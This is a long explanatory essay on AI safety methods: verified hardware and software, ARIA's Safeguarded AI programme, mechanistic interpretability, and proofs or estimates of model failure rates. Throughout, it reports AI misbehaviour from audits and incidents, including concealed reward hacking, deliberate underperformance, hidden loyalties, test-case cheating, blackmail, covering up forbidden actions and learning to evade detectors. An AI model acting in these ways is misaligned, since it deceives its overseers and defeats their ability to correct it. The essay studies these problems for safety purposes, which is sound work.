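Dickson also objects that nobody can model the threats that worry people most. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that machines that make DNA should operate only if given a proof of safety. Dickson argues that to know precisely what a new virus would do to people, you would have to simulate it inside a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has around 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that the proposal requires about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

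One reply to Dickson on the Alignment Forum accused him of attacking a proposal much more ambitious than the real one. The original idea included narrower guarantees, such as a proof that a DNA machine can't make certain pathogens. Someone could specify this guarantee by listing the forbidden sequences, although a list would miss a pathogen nobody has seen before.

Ammann proposes a check that could cover new viruses too. To show that a virus can't infect people, she argues, you can compare every protein the virus can make with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether any pair would let the virus into a cell. If none would, the virus can't infect anyone, so you don't need to simulate the infection. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which need to enter cells, but she accepts this for the sake of caution. She says that nobody can do this properly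 yet.

This example shows how a clever choice of specification can turn a hopeless modeling problem into a very hard one by leaving out some kinds of harm. A virus that destroys wheat could cause a famine without ever entering a human cell. Someone could add crops to the specification, then livestock, then soil bacteria, and each addition may be provable. But the claim that the list is complete is not a theorem about proteins, so people would have to judge it in the usual way.

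Dickson's other example is a chatbot that must not produce misinformation. Its makers can't know whether a user will post the answer online, put it in a speech or ignore it, so they don't know whose mind they would have to model. Misinformation is also hard to define, since a real photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

Ammann mostly concedes this point. She doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what individual people do. It suits fields with a solid scientific basis and no chaotic behavior, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Groups can be easier to predict than individuals. Grid operators can predict fairly well how many kettles a city will boil, even though nobody knows when a particular person will next boil one. But an AI system that tries to manipulate people could target the individuals whom such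 averages don't describe.

### Do the models need perfect data?

Even with a perfect set of physical laws, we could predict nothing without knowing the state things start in. Dickson thinks that for most serious threats nobody could measure that state well enough. In 2024, scientists published a detailed map of about a millionth of a human brain, which took years of work and filled 1.4 million gigabytes.

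Ammann replies that only exact predictions need complete starting data. A bridge engineer doesn't need to know where every truck will be, only the greatest weight the bridge might have to carry. This answer is convincing for bridges, but less so when small differences grow quickly, as in weather, because the range of possible outcomes soon becomes too wide to rule out anything important. Verifying for a short period and then checking the real state again would help, as long as nothing irreversible happens in between.

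Dickson also thinks the proponents hope for failure rates of 0%. Ammann replies that a guarantee can be a proven limit on a probability. The critic on the Alignment Forum thought Dickson's objections were fairly reasonable against Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme claims, but that he wrongly assumed other proposals were essentially the same. That correction is fair, but the more moderate proposals still face the problem of defining harm, because even a proof that the probability of harm is below 1% needs a definition of harm.

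### Proving things about what the AI makes

Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid much of this by deploying programs that AI writes, each with a machine-checkable proof, instead of neural networks. Tegmark compares this to how we treat a brilliant human colleague. If Yoshua Bengio invented a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, we would ask him to write it down so we could verify it, rather than put him in the rocket to steer.

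Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this to hardware. A chip could run only programs that come with the right proof, much as the lock opens only with the right key. In their example, terrorists ask an AI for a deadly virus. Chips would not run an uncertified AI, the laboratory's machines would not make DNA without a proof of safety, and drones would not take off to spread the virus. The terrorists would have to get past all these barriers.

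Some of these barriers have to recognize harm, and proving a DNA sequence safe runs into Dickson's objection again. Others only have to keep out anyone without authorization, as a lock does. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with easier tasks, such as proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, before anyone works out how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct". There is plenty of weak security to fix. They write that the code meant to prevent an unauthorized launch of American nuclear missiles was "00000000" for 15 years.

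The proofs hold whatever the AI's aims are, so they don't show that the AI is aligned, and they aren't meant to. For tasks where people can state everything they want, proof makes the AI's alignment much less important.

The AI can choose anything the specification leaves open. A misaligned AI asked for a compression program could supply one that always restores the file but takes a thousand years on files containing a certain phrase. Ammann proposes limiting such choices by requiring a proof that the AI's solution is correct and that it is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that solution or decline, so it can't hide anything else in its answer. Most practical tasks have many acceptable solutions, so people would need a rule for picking one, such as choosing the shortest. She would also accept a weaker limit on how much information the AI's choice could contain.

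The route also has trouble replacing AI systems that people want to use directly. Hatfield-Dodds likes verified software but doubts that explicit programs will match machine learning at what it does best. Nobody has written a program by hand that converses as well as a language model. Tegmark conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, they will be able to export a larger share of what they know as verifiable code. He points out that cats can't code at all, while people can turn a modest fraction of their knowledge into programs. He may be right about AI, but a comparison of cats and people is weak evidence for his conjecture.

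Hatfield-Dodds's other worry is that someone will always be tempted to skip the safe step. An AI that only answers questions becomes an agent as soon as a user repeatedly asks it what a robot should do next and sends the robot each answer. Chips that block unproven programs could prevent this, but only if nearly all powerful chips did so. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want a global industry standard. Users would also need to know that their machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Dickson doubts that they could. Ammann would rely on cryptographic methods and hardware that nobody has tampered with, which may work but requires more assumptions.

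So proof can replace alignment for some of the work people want from AI, and it can make the rest of the world harder for a misaligned AI to attack. But nobody has written a specification that would make alignment unnecessary for an AI that talks to people, advises them or acts for them in open-ended situations.

### ARIA changes course

The largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice, ARIA's £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, has moved in the direction this suggests. Dalrymple directed it at first. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper". ARIA set aside £18 million for a non-profit organization to develop the machine learning the scheme needed, and funded up to five teams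 to prepare full proposals.

ARIA cancelled this part of the programme in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the programme had planned to pay for would arrive soon anyway. When he told colleagues that he would probably not select any of the teams, one colleague asked why they didn't just stop. ARIA moved the money to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, which new AI models could use as they appeared.

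In the second thesis, written in May 2026, the new director, Ammann, adds that the programme changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. It would now concentrate on making society more resilient. Ammann wants fleets of AI agents to produce verified software and hardware far faster than people could, starting with cybersecurity. An earlier programme in the United States had shown on a small scale that verified software could protect real systems. Its verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on systems that included a helicopter with people aboard. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

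ARIA now invites teams to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties. The teams have to state their assumptions and the kinds of attack they are defending against, and a separate team tries to break what they build. The proofs are meant to show that a component is secure, not that a machine is harmless. The programme may later expand, since its second thesis lists energy, transport and medical devices as possible applications. But its immediate goal is no longer to put a proven gatekeeper between a powerful AI and the world.

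AI made proofs easier to find sooner than ARIA had planned, so the change has little to do with difficulty in finding them. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme therefore builds tools that help people check these, for example by generating surprising cases that a specification allows. Another part studies how people with different interests could agree on which risks are acceptable.

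AI could also help write the specifications, but a misaligned assistant could do damage at this step by leaving out a case that matters. The thesis lists this dependence among its open questions. ARIA assumes that AI agents can be very useful for this work without anyone having to trust them blindly, but how useful depends on how aligned and reliable they are. Ammann is still asking whether it is safe to assume that the leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

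## How much of a model can be understood, and how much would need to be?

Developers can't yet specify everything they want from an AI system that advises people or acts for them in open-ended situations, so they need to know what it is trying to do. Mechanistic interpretability could, in principle, let them find out. Researchers can now explain parts of a model's computation well enough to predict what happens when they interfere with those parts, but they can't explain enough to show that the model has no hidden aims. The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both stopped making complete understanding their main goal.

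### Features and superposition

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, one for each unit. Researchers once hoped that each unit would stand for one recognizable thing. In models that process images, some units do. Amodei describes a car detector that responds when a wheel detector is active just below the car. But he and his colleagues found that most units in language models responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts.

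The cause is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units and letting the concepts overlap. Suppose that a layer has only two units and has to represent three concepts. Its activations are then a point in a plane, and the network can give each concept its own direction, with 120 degrees between any two. A later layer can tell how strongly a concept is present by measuring how far the point lies in that concept's direction. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the three readings are

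$$1,\qquad \cos 120^\circ = -\tfrac{1}{2},\qquad \cos 240^\circ = -\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A ReLU unit turns negative numbers into zero, leaving only the correct reading. If the first two concepts are present together, each reads 1/2 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works best when few concepts are present together, which is usually the case because few sentences are about Dallas, enzymes and sarcasm all at once.

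Researchers call these directions features. They look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations $x$ as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. In a common version, training minimizes

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i,\qquad\text{where}\quad \hat{x}=b+\sum_i f_i d_i .$$

Here $d_i$ is the $i$-th direction in the dictionary, $f_i \ge 0$ is how strongly it is active, and $b$ is a constant. The first term penalizes an inaccurate copy, and the second penalizes using many directions at once. A larger $\lambda$ tends to make the features easier to interpret but the copy less accurate. The copy always leaves out some of the activation, and the features don't explain what the part left over does.

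The features that Amodei's colleagues found this way include "genres of music that express discontent". Researchers can turn a feature up or down to test whether the model uses it. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

By April 2025, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and had another AI system label them. Amodei guessed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of them. Even a complete list of features would not explain how they work together.

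### Tracing a circuit

A circuit is a group of connected features that carries out part of a computation. In the Dallas example, one circuit leads from "Dallas" to "Texas", and another from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". When Amodei described this work, researchers had found only a small number of circuits, mostly by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, traced a case closer to deception. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

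The researchers traced the loss of accuracy to attention, the operation that lets a model at one point in a text draw on information from other points. The point receiving information has a "query", every point that might supply it has a "key", and more information flows when the two match. Features that detect harm affected the keys, features related to refusal affected the query, and together they weakened the match with the correct answer. A single refusal feature was responsible on the query side, and suppressing it raised accuracy to 93%, recovering about 87% of the loss.

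This is a good explanation because it identifies a cause and predicts the effect of removing it. But it covers only one behavior of one model on very simple questions. It also shows that a small mechanism can be enough to make a model give wrong answers, which matters for anyone hoping to show that a model has no such mechanism.

Methods developed since then make a model's intermediate steps easier to read. One, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. It is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each number at a later stage would change if each number at an earlier stage changed slightly. The lens averages such tables over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in another *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts the activations into groups and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.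 In their tests, this version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its activations into ordinary text, and reports that Claude has a kind of mental workspace holding thoughts that don't appear in its output. These tools are much easier to use than a list of 30 million features. But a fluent translation can still leave something out, so researchers have to check it in other ways, such as changing the activations and watching what the model does.

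### Can auditors find a hidden aim?

Some of the best-known evidence that auditors can find hidden aims comes from the experiment Amodei described, in which teams at Anthropic looked for a flaw that another team had planted. For that experiment, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and then to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. In another 2025 auditing game, black-box access (inputs and outputs only) was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. This result shows a limit of behavioral tests, but it does not show that examining the models' internals would have been enough.

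People can't play such a game twice with the same model, because they know the answer after the first time. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each was a version of the openly available Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret loyalty to a country or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The researchers planted each behavior with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used either a weaker or a stronger method to train each model not to confess.

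The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in every condition and had one extra tool in most of them. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior and succeeded if any was right.

It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The three best tools did not look inside the model. Each used a helper model to write many varied prompts. The best had the audited model continue plain text outside the chat format, which raised success to 58.0%. The second had it write the user's next message instead of its own reply (53.2%), and the third made it begin its reply with chosen words (51.6%).

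Tools that read or altered a model's internals did less well. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on the models trained more strongly against confessing. With one tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, overall success fell to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, so the agent pursued false leads.

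Access to the internals did help in some cases. With chat alone, the agent identified one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, because the tool showed active features about regulation and criticism of government and the agent then asked about those subjects. Another model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing code that only handled the test cases. Its features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about coding and did not find the cheating. A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5 might have made better use of the same evidence.

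On the hardest group of models, average success was only 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group most resembles a future model that hides its aims on its own. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their narrow training leaves fairly readable traces, so a future model of that kind may be harder to audit than any of theirs. The agent was also looking for a behavior that was certain to be there. Someone auditing a real model has to decide whether there is anything to find, and can't tell that from a list of ten guesses.

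Still, the comparison may underrate interpretability. Companies work harder to make their models sound friendly and honest than researchers do with their experimental ones. The outputs of a company's model might therefore reveal less about its aims than the outputs in these experiments, while its internals might reveal about as much.

Anthropic already uses interpretability tools on the models it releases. In its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the investigator that looked for effects of evaluation awareness had these tools. Jack Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that, according to its system card (the report a company publishes on a model's abilities and risks), the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that the team has put a lot of effort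 into investigating incidents, including attacks on real people's computers and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. A model's internals can help investigators learn what it was "thinking" when it acted.

Such an investigation starts from a known event, so it is easier than searching for an aim that has never appeared in a model's behavior. The test in "Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur", which Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* listed in January 2026, is easier for a similar reason. Catching an overt saboteur is useful, but the argument against behavioral tests concerns models that don't sabotage overtly.

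### The isolated demand for rigor

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to build highly reliable safeguards against a deceptive AI. The reasoning is that a clever enough AI can say whatever its examiners want to hear, but faking its own computations seems much harder. In 2025, he explained why he had changed his mind. He first presented his argument as a reply to Amodei's essay, then acknowledged that Amodei hadn't explicitly made such a strong claim.

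Nanda accepts that outputs alone are unreliable, but he objects that people who say so often assume interpretability doesn't have equally deep flaws. He calls this an isolated demand for rigor, because they hold tests to a strict standard that they don't apply to interpretability. If a clean test record proves little because a deceptive model might have passed, then a clean scan of the model's internals also proves little, because the scan might have missed something.

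The scanner could miss something even if models never tried to hide their thoughts, because of superposition and errors in the best current tools. The hardest task is to prove that nothing in the model deceives. Nanda asks whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to do that.

A rough calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that a hidden aim involves $k$ features, and that researchers have found each of the model's features with probability $c$, independently of the others. The chance that they have found at least one of the $k$ is

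$$1-(1-c)^k .$$

If researchers have found 3% of a model's features (Amodei's figure), they have a 95% chance of having found at least one of the features involved in an aim that uses 100, but only a 14% chance for an aim that uses five. If an aim uses a single feature, researchers need to find 99.9% of all features to be 99.9% sure of having found it. In a model with a billion features, that would leave a million unexplained.

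The calculation favors interpretability in two ways. It leaves out the need for researchers to recognize the feature, which may be difficult if each one contributes only a little to the aim. It also treats the chances as independent, which they probably aren't, because a dictionary learns common features more easily than rare ones, and a feature that is active only when a model could seize power would be very rare.

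Nanda concludes that neither interpretability nor behavioral methods will make safeguards for superintelligence highly reliable without a breakthrough. By "highly reliable" he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doubts that anyone can be that confident about any complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations. As he sees it, people can choose not to build superintelligence, first use less powerful AI systems to find better methods, or go ahead without reliable safeguards and "roll the dice".

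He still wants people to work on interpretability, as one of several imperfect methods. An internal scan is most useful when it fails for different reasons than behavioral tests, because it can then catch models those tests miss. Interpretability could also help with the first very powerful systems, which may be dangerous but should be easier to examine than a superintelligence.

Nanda would also strengthen the behavioral methods. For example, testers could edit a model's written reasoning so that the model appears to have already concluded it is not being tested. They could also train it to be more forthcoming, or plant false beliefs in it and see what it does.

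His charge is a good objection to trusting only evidence from a model's internals. But it doesn't show that the two kinds of evidence are equally good, because one flawed method can be worse than another. One of his main alternatives was reading a model's written reasoning, which in 2025 he considered an easier way to make progress than interpretability. That alternative has since become weaker. Lindsey reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, developers who want to follow that reasoning have to examine the models' internals.

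### If AI does the research

Nanda is pessimistic about what human researchers will achieve, but he says he can't reason well about what brilliant AI researchers could do with thousands of years' worth of work. They might make breakthroughs that he can't foresee, or inspect every feature in detail, which no human team could do. He thinks this could plausibly happen before superintelligence, but he would probably have such researchers work first on ways for AI systems to supervise each other.

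The AI systems doing the research would also have to be trustworthy. A misaligned system could label dangerous features of its successor as harmless. Developers could have different systems label the same features and compare the results, but they would still need a reason to trust at least one of the systems.

In the discussion that followed, someone proposed a way to deal with the part of a model that isn't understood. If you understand 99.9% of the model, you could run only that part, which would remove any machinery for deception in the other 0.1%. If what remained could still do useful research, you could use it to understand more, or to supervise the full model.

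This would change the goal from finding every danger to keeping only what is known to be safe, a much better position for a cautious developer. But another participant knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the small part of a model it was meant to explain. A copy built from features might also preserve things that nobody has understood. For example, a feature labeled "uncertainty" could be active at 0.31 or 0.87, and the difference might carry information missing from the label. Many habits that each make sense could also combine into something nobody expected. So the proposal needs a stricter understanding than labeling each feature.

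### One explanation or several?

A percentage also means little unless researchers agree on what counts as understanding part of a model. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines a mechanistic explanation as one that is about the network itself, refers to things that are really in it, shows step by step how causes produce the output, and can be refuted by further evidence. A probe that only correlates with lying doesn't meet this definition because it doesn't show how the network produces the lie.

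In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual criteria lead to a single explanation. They trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either check succeeds. The intermediate steps differ, so researchers might be able to tell which method a network uses.

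The XOR network had two hidden layers of three units each, which is small enough to check every candidate. The researchers used two standard strategies. In one, they looked for a circuit that works like the whole network by itself. If $S$ is the circuit, $g$ the network and $X$ the set of inputs, the circuit's error is the share of inputs on which the two disagree:

$$1-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}[S(x)=g(x)].$$

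In the other, they started with an algorithm and looked for units whose activations follow its intermediate steps. To check a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs.

Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Many different circuits had zero error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. The researchers tried two algorithms for XOR, and both matched the network perfectly, each in more than one place.

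Méloux and colleagues suggest that this may not matter if people want explanations only to predict or control a network. That seems right for XOR, since every account gives the same four outputs. Having several explanations is more troubling when the question is whether a model has a hidden aim. One explanation might describe the model as only reporting what it finds, while another that fits the same evidence includes a step that checks whether anyone is watching. To choose between them, researchers would have to find a situation in which the two make different predictions, so they would face part of the difficulty they have with behavioral tests. They would still be better off than with outputs alone, because an explanation also has to fit what happens when they alter the network from inside.

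Larger networks make it much harder to find the candidates. Six hidden units have only 64 possible subsets, while a thousand components have $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$. Méloux and colleagues, citing Adolfi and colleagues, say that listing all the circuits in a complex model is infeasible. Researchers therefore usually judge components one at a time. This can mislead them when either of two components can produce a behavior, because removing just one changes nothing and both look irrelevant.

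As with verification, a particular circuit may be easy to find even when searching every possibility is hard. Goel and colleagues found one that explained most of the effect they were studying. But they knew which behavior they wanted to explain, unlike someone looking for an unknown aim.

### Why the pessimists want more than a scan

Yudkowsky argues that people can't rely on behavior, which could be a reason to support interpretability. But *AGI Ruin*, in the version MIRI publishes, has a section on why it is hard to make interpretability good enough to be useful.

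In item 25 of his 2022 list "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that people knew very little about what happens inside models, and that graphs of where a model focuses its attention don't help if the question is "So was it planning how to kill us or not?" The tools have improved a great deal since then. Reading out an intermediate step in a model's reasoning comes closer to what he was asking for, but the tools still can't rule out such a plan.

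In the next item, Yudkowsky supposes that researchers do learn that a moderately powerful system is planning to kill everyone. Knowing this doesn't tell them how to build a stronger system that isn't. Google DeepMind might refuse to run its system, and Facebook's researchers might destroy the world two years later. That outcome depends on Facebook carrying on regardless. If the evidence were clear enough to make governments or rival companies stop, detection would gain time for someone to find a solution. Yudkowsky has little hope of that, but this doubt is about people and institutions rather than interpretability.

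The technical objection in item 27 is that if developers train a model to avoid setting off a detector of bad thoughts, they partly train it to have fewer bad thoughts and partly to have ones that are harder to detect. Suppose a model deceives its users in 100 out of 10,000 tasks and the detector catches 90 of these. The developers then penalize the model for every alarm until the alarms stop. The lack of alarms doesn't show whether the model has become honest, still deceives users in the 10 tasks that the detector missed, or still deceives them in all 100 but in ways that no longer trigger an alarm.

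This is a problem for Amodei's hope that interpretability can work like an MRI scan, which a doctor uses to diagnose a disease, prescribe a drug, and then check whether the treatment is working. Unlike a tumor, a model might learn to evade the scan if the results influence its training. Developers could keep one detector out of training and use it only for a final check. But if they retrained a model each time it failed and released the first version that passed, they would still be selecting for versions that the detector can't catch. This selection pressure would be weaker than that of training directly against the detector, but it would build up with each attempt.

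Yudkowsky argues in item 28 that an AI smarter than people will consider possibilities they wouldn't think of, so they can't check all of them in their own heads. People might read a complete and accurate record of its thoughts without understanding it, just as someone who has just learned the rules of chess could read every move in a grandmaster's analysis and still not see the trap. In item 33, he expects an AI's thoughts to be too alien to translate well into human ones, so people might not be able to read such a record at all. The features that researchers have already labeled are some evidence against this, though they may be the easiest to translate.

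The pessimists don't treat interpretability as sufficient. Soares asks for a theory of how AI minds work that is good enough to guide the design of a safe one. A brain scan would only let developers inspect a mind they had already built, so Anthropic could achieve everything Amodei hoped for from one and still lack that theory.

### The laboratories change their aims

In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was less confident about a true "MRI for AI" that could diagnose problems even in very advanced systems, though he said he would bet strongly on it within five to ten years (about 2030 to 2035). He feared that powerful AI would come sooner, but hoped export controls on chips would secure a lead over China of one or two years, which could give interpretability time to catch up.

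Detecting most problems is a lower bar than showing that there are none. It would make a model safer, as a good medical checkup does for a patient, but it would not reassure someone who worries about the one problem it misses.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and six colleagues, December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved over the past year from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to working directly on problems that matter for making AGI go well, and measuring its progress by experiment. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supports the change by citing Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simply adjusting the activations worked better than more complex methods. He wants researchers to choose measurable tasks that stand in for a real safety goal, so that they can tell whether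 a method helps.

By June 2026, the team was doing work that its older definition of the field might not have covered. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) investigated unwanted traits that Google's Gemini model picks up when it is trained on answers written by another model, its teacher. The traits included confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in one very artificial scenario. For some small sets of prompts, removing the examples did not get rid of these two traits, but having a different teacher write the answers did. The researchers found this useful result by changing the training data rather than by tracing a circuit. They still don't know exactly which examples pass on the traits, or what about those examples does it.

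Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that it had mainly pursued the long-term goal of fully understanding how neural networks work, but that over the previous year it had shifted substantially toward research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding root causes of unwanted behavior. It also continues basic research on how models think and how their training generalizes.

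Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Models have misbehaved in real situations, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and people who train them need help now. These reasons don't show that complete understanding is impossible, since a team could postpone it just because other work is more urgent. But if full understanding has to come before very powerful AI, it matters that two of the teams best placed to pursue it now spend most of their effort on something else. Unless other researchers take up the work, the best chance of meeting that deadline may be Nanda's exception, in which AI systems do the research.

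## Can partial understanding be turned into a guarantee?

Researchers who understand only part of a model can sometimes use that understanding to prove a limit on how often the whole model fails, or at least to estimate its failure rate. This could offer a standard between passing tests and full proof, because it would give a numerical limit or estimate based on how the model works. So far the approach has worked only for small networks on simple tasks. Nobody knows how to find the necessary explanations for a large trained model, and someone would still have to decide which failures to count.

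### A proof that uses an explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one layer and about 8,300 weights. A computer can test a model on all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible lists of four numbers, so the researchers knew the models' true accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

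Trying every list is already a proof that requires no understanding of the model. But it takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations, and each extra number in the list would multiply the work by more than 64. The researchers wanted shorter proofs that still covered every list.

The first step was to work out how the models do the task. A model attends more to larger numbers and copies the one it attends to most. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 50 gets over 200,000 times as much attention as 40. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

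Gross and colleagues prove that, in a network of this design, a mixture of smaller numbers can't mislead the model if none of them can do so alone. The last number needs separate treatment because the model gives its answer from that position. Suppose the model answers 50 for every list that ends in 30 and has only 50s and 10s in the first three places, with at least one 50. If the same holds with 20s and with 30s in place of the 10s, the model must also answer 50 for the list 10, 20, 50, 30. So a computer has to check only lists with at most three different numbers, and it can cover all their orders at once by assuming the worst one. That leaves fewer than 200,000 cases.

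This proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, some 4 million times fewer than trying every list, and it guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.31% across the models. On average, then, a model gets at most about 787,000 of the 16.8 million lists wrong. The actual number is about 13,000. The guaranteed maximum is higher because the proof has to count a list as wrong whenever it can't establish that the model's answer is right.

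An even shorter proof lumps together the numbers well below the largest and assumes that the most harmful of them is present. It takes $2^{21}$ operations, but the guaranteed accuracy falls to 70.2%. The guarantee would be 34.9%, for about the same amount of computation, if the proof didn't exploit the fact that some parts of the calculation barely depend on some of their inputs. Understanding the models therefore made the proofs much shorter and recovered some of the accuracy lost to the shortcuts.

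The general argument in these proofs holds for any weights, so a wrong explanation leads to a weak guarantee but never a false one. A strong guarantee is therefore good evidence for the explanation. Among the shorter proofs, the guarantees were indeed tighter for models whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely.

### When small errors add up

The simple pattern leaves out many small contributions to the calculation. Gross and colleagues could bound these by multiplying several tables of weights together and examining the result. When they tried to save work by simplifying each table separately, they had to assume that the leftover errors would combine in the worst possible way. The bound they could prove on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof gave no useful guarantee.

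Suppose a calculation has 10,000 leftover errors, each of size 0.001, and the right answer scores 1 higher than the next-best answer. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about $\sqrt{10{,}000}\times 0.001 = 0.1$. If they all point the same way, the total is 10, which is enough to change the answer. A proof has to allow for a total of 10 unless someone can prove that the errors don't line up.

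Gross and colleagues suspect that such errors often have no short, readable reason for not building up from layer to layer. They suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about the typical case. Such guarantees are reasonable for errors that arise by accident, but less reassuring if training has produced many small contributions that cancel on almost every input and add up on a few, which is one form a hidden aim could take.

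### Estimates that can be revised

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has been trying to develop guarantees of this weaker kind. ARC has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out the basic idea in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). The idea is to reason about a calculation as one would in a proof, but to fill the gaps with default assumptions that later arguments can overturn. They call an algorithm that does this a heuristic estimator.

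The main default is to treat two things as independent until someone gives a reason not to. For example, how many whole numbers from 1 to 600 are divisible by both 4 and 6? A quarter are divisible by 4 and a sixth by 6. If the two conditions were independent, both would hold for 1/24 of the numbers, or 25 of them. Then someone points out that both conditions require an even number. Half of the numbers are even, and of these, half are divisible by 4 and a third by 6. If we now assume independence among the even numbers only, the estimate becomes

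$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac13=\tfrac1{12},$$

or 50 numbers, which is exactly right. In general,

$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\,P(B)+\operatorname{Cov}(A,B),$$

where the last term, the covariance, measures how far the two conditions tend to occur together. The estimator sets it to zero until it receives an argument for another value. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it already has the argument about even numbers, it should not still answer 25.

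Unlike a correct proof, an estimate like this can turn out to be badly wrong as people learn more. Christiano and colleagues left open whether any estimator can use all the good arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones.

ARC's estimates also differ from test results. Suppose a network reads strings of 100 bits, and a crude analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0. Someone runs it on 100 strings and gets 1 every time. A tester would conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, from 2025, argues that a "mechanistic" estimator should answer $100/2^{100}$, which is practically zero, because nothing in the analysis connects those 100 strings to any others. To answer 1, the estimator would need an explanation of why the network behaves that way. Not extrapolating from the tests makes sense for a model that may behave well only when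 it recognizes a test, though it would be absurd in daily life.

### Estimating what almost never happens

ARC wants to use such estimates for events too rare to show up in tests. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Finding one by running the model on random inputs would take about $10^{18}$ runs, but about 3 million runs are enough to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities.

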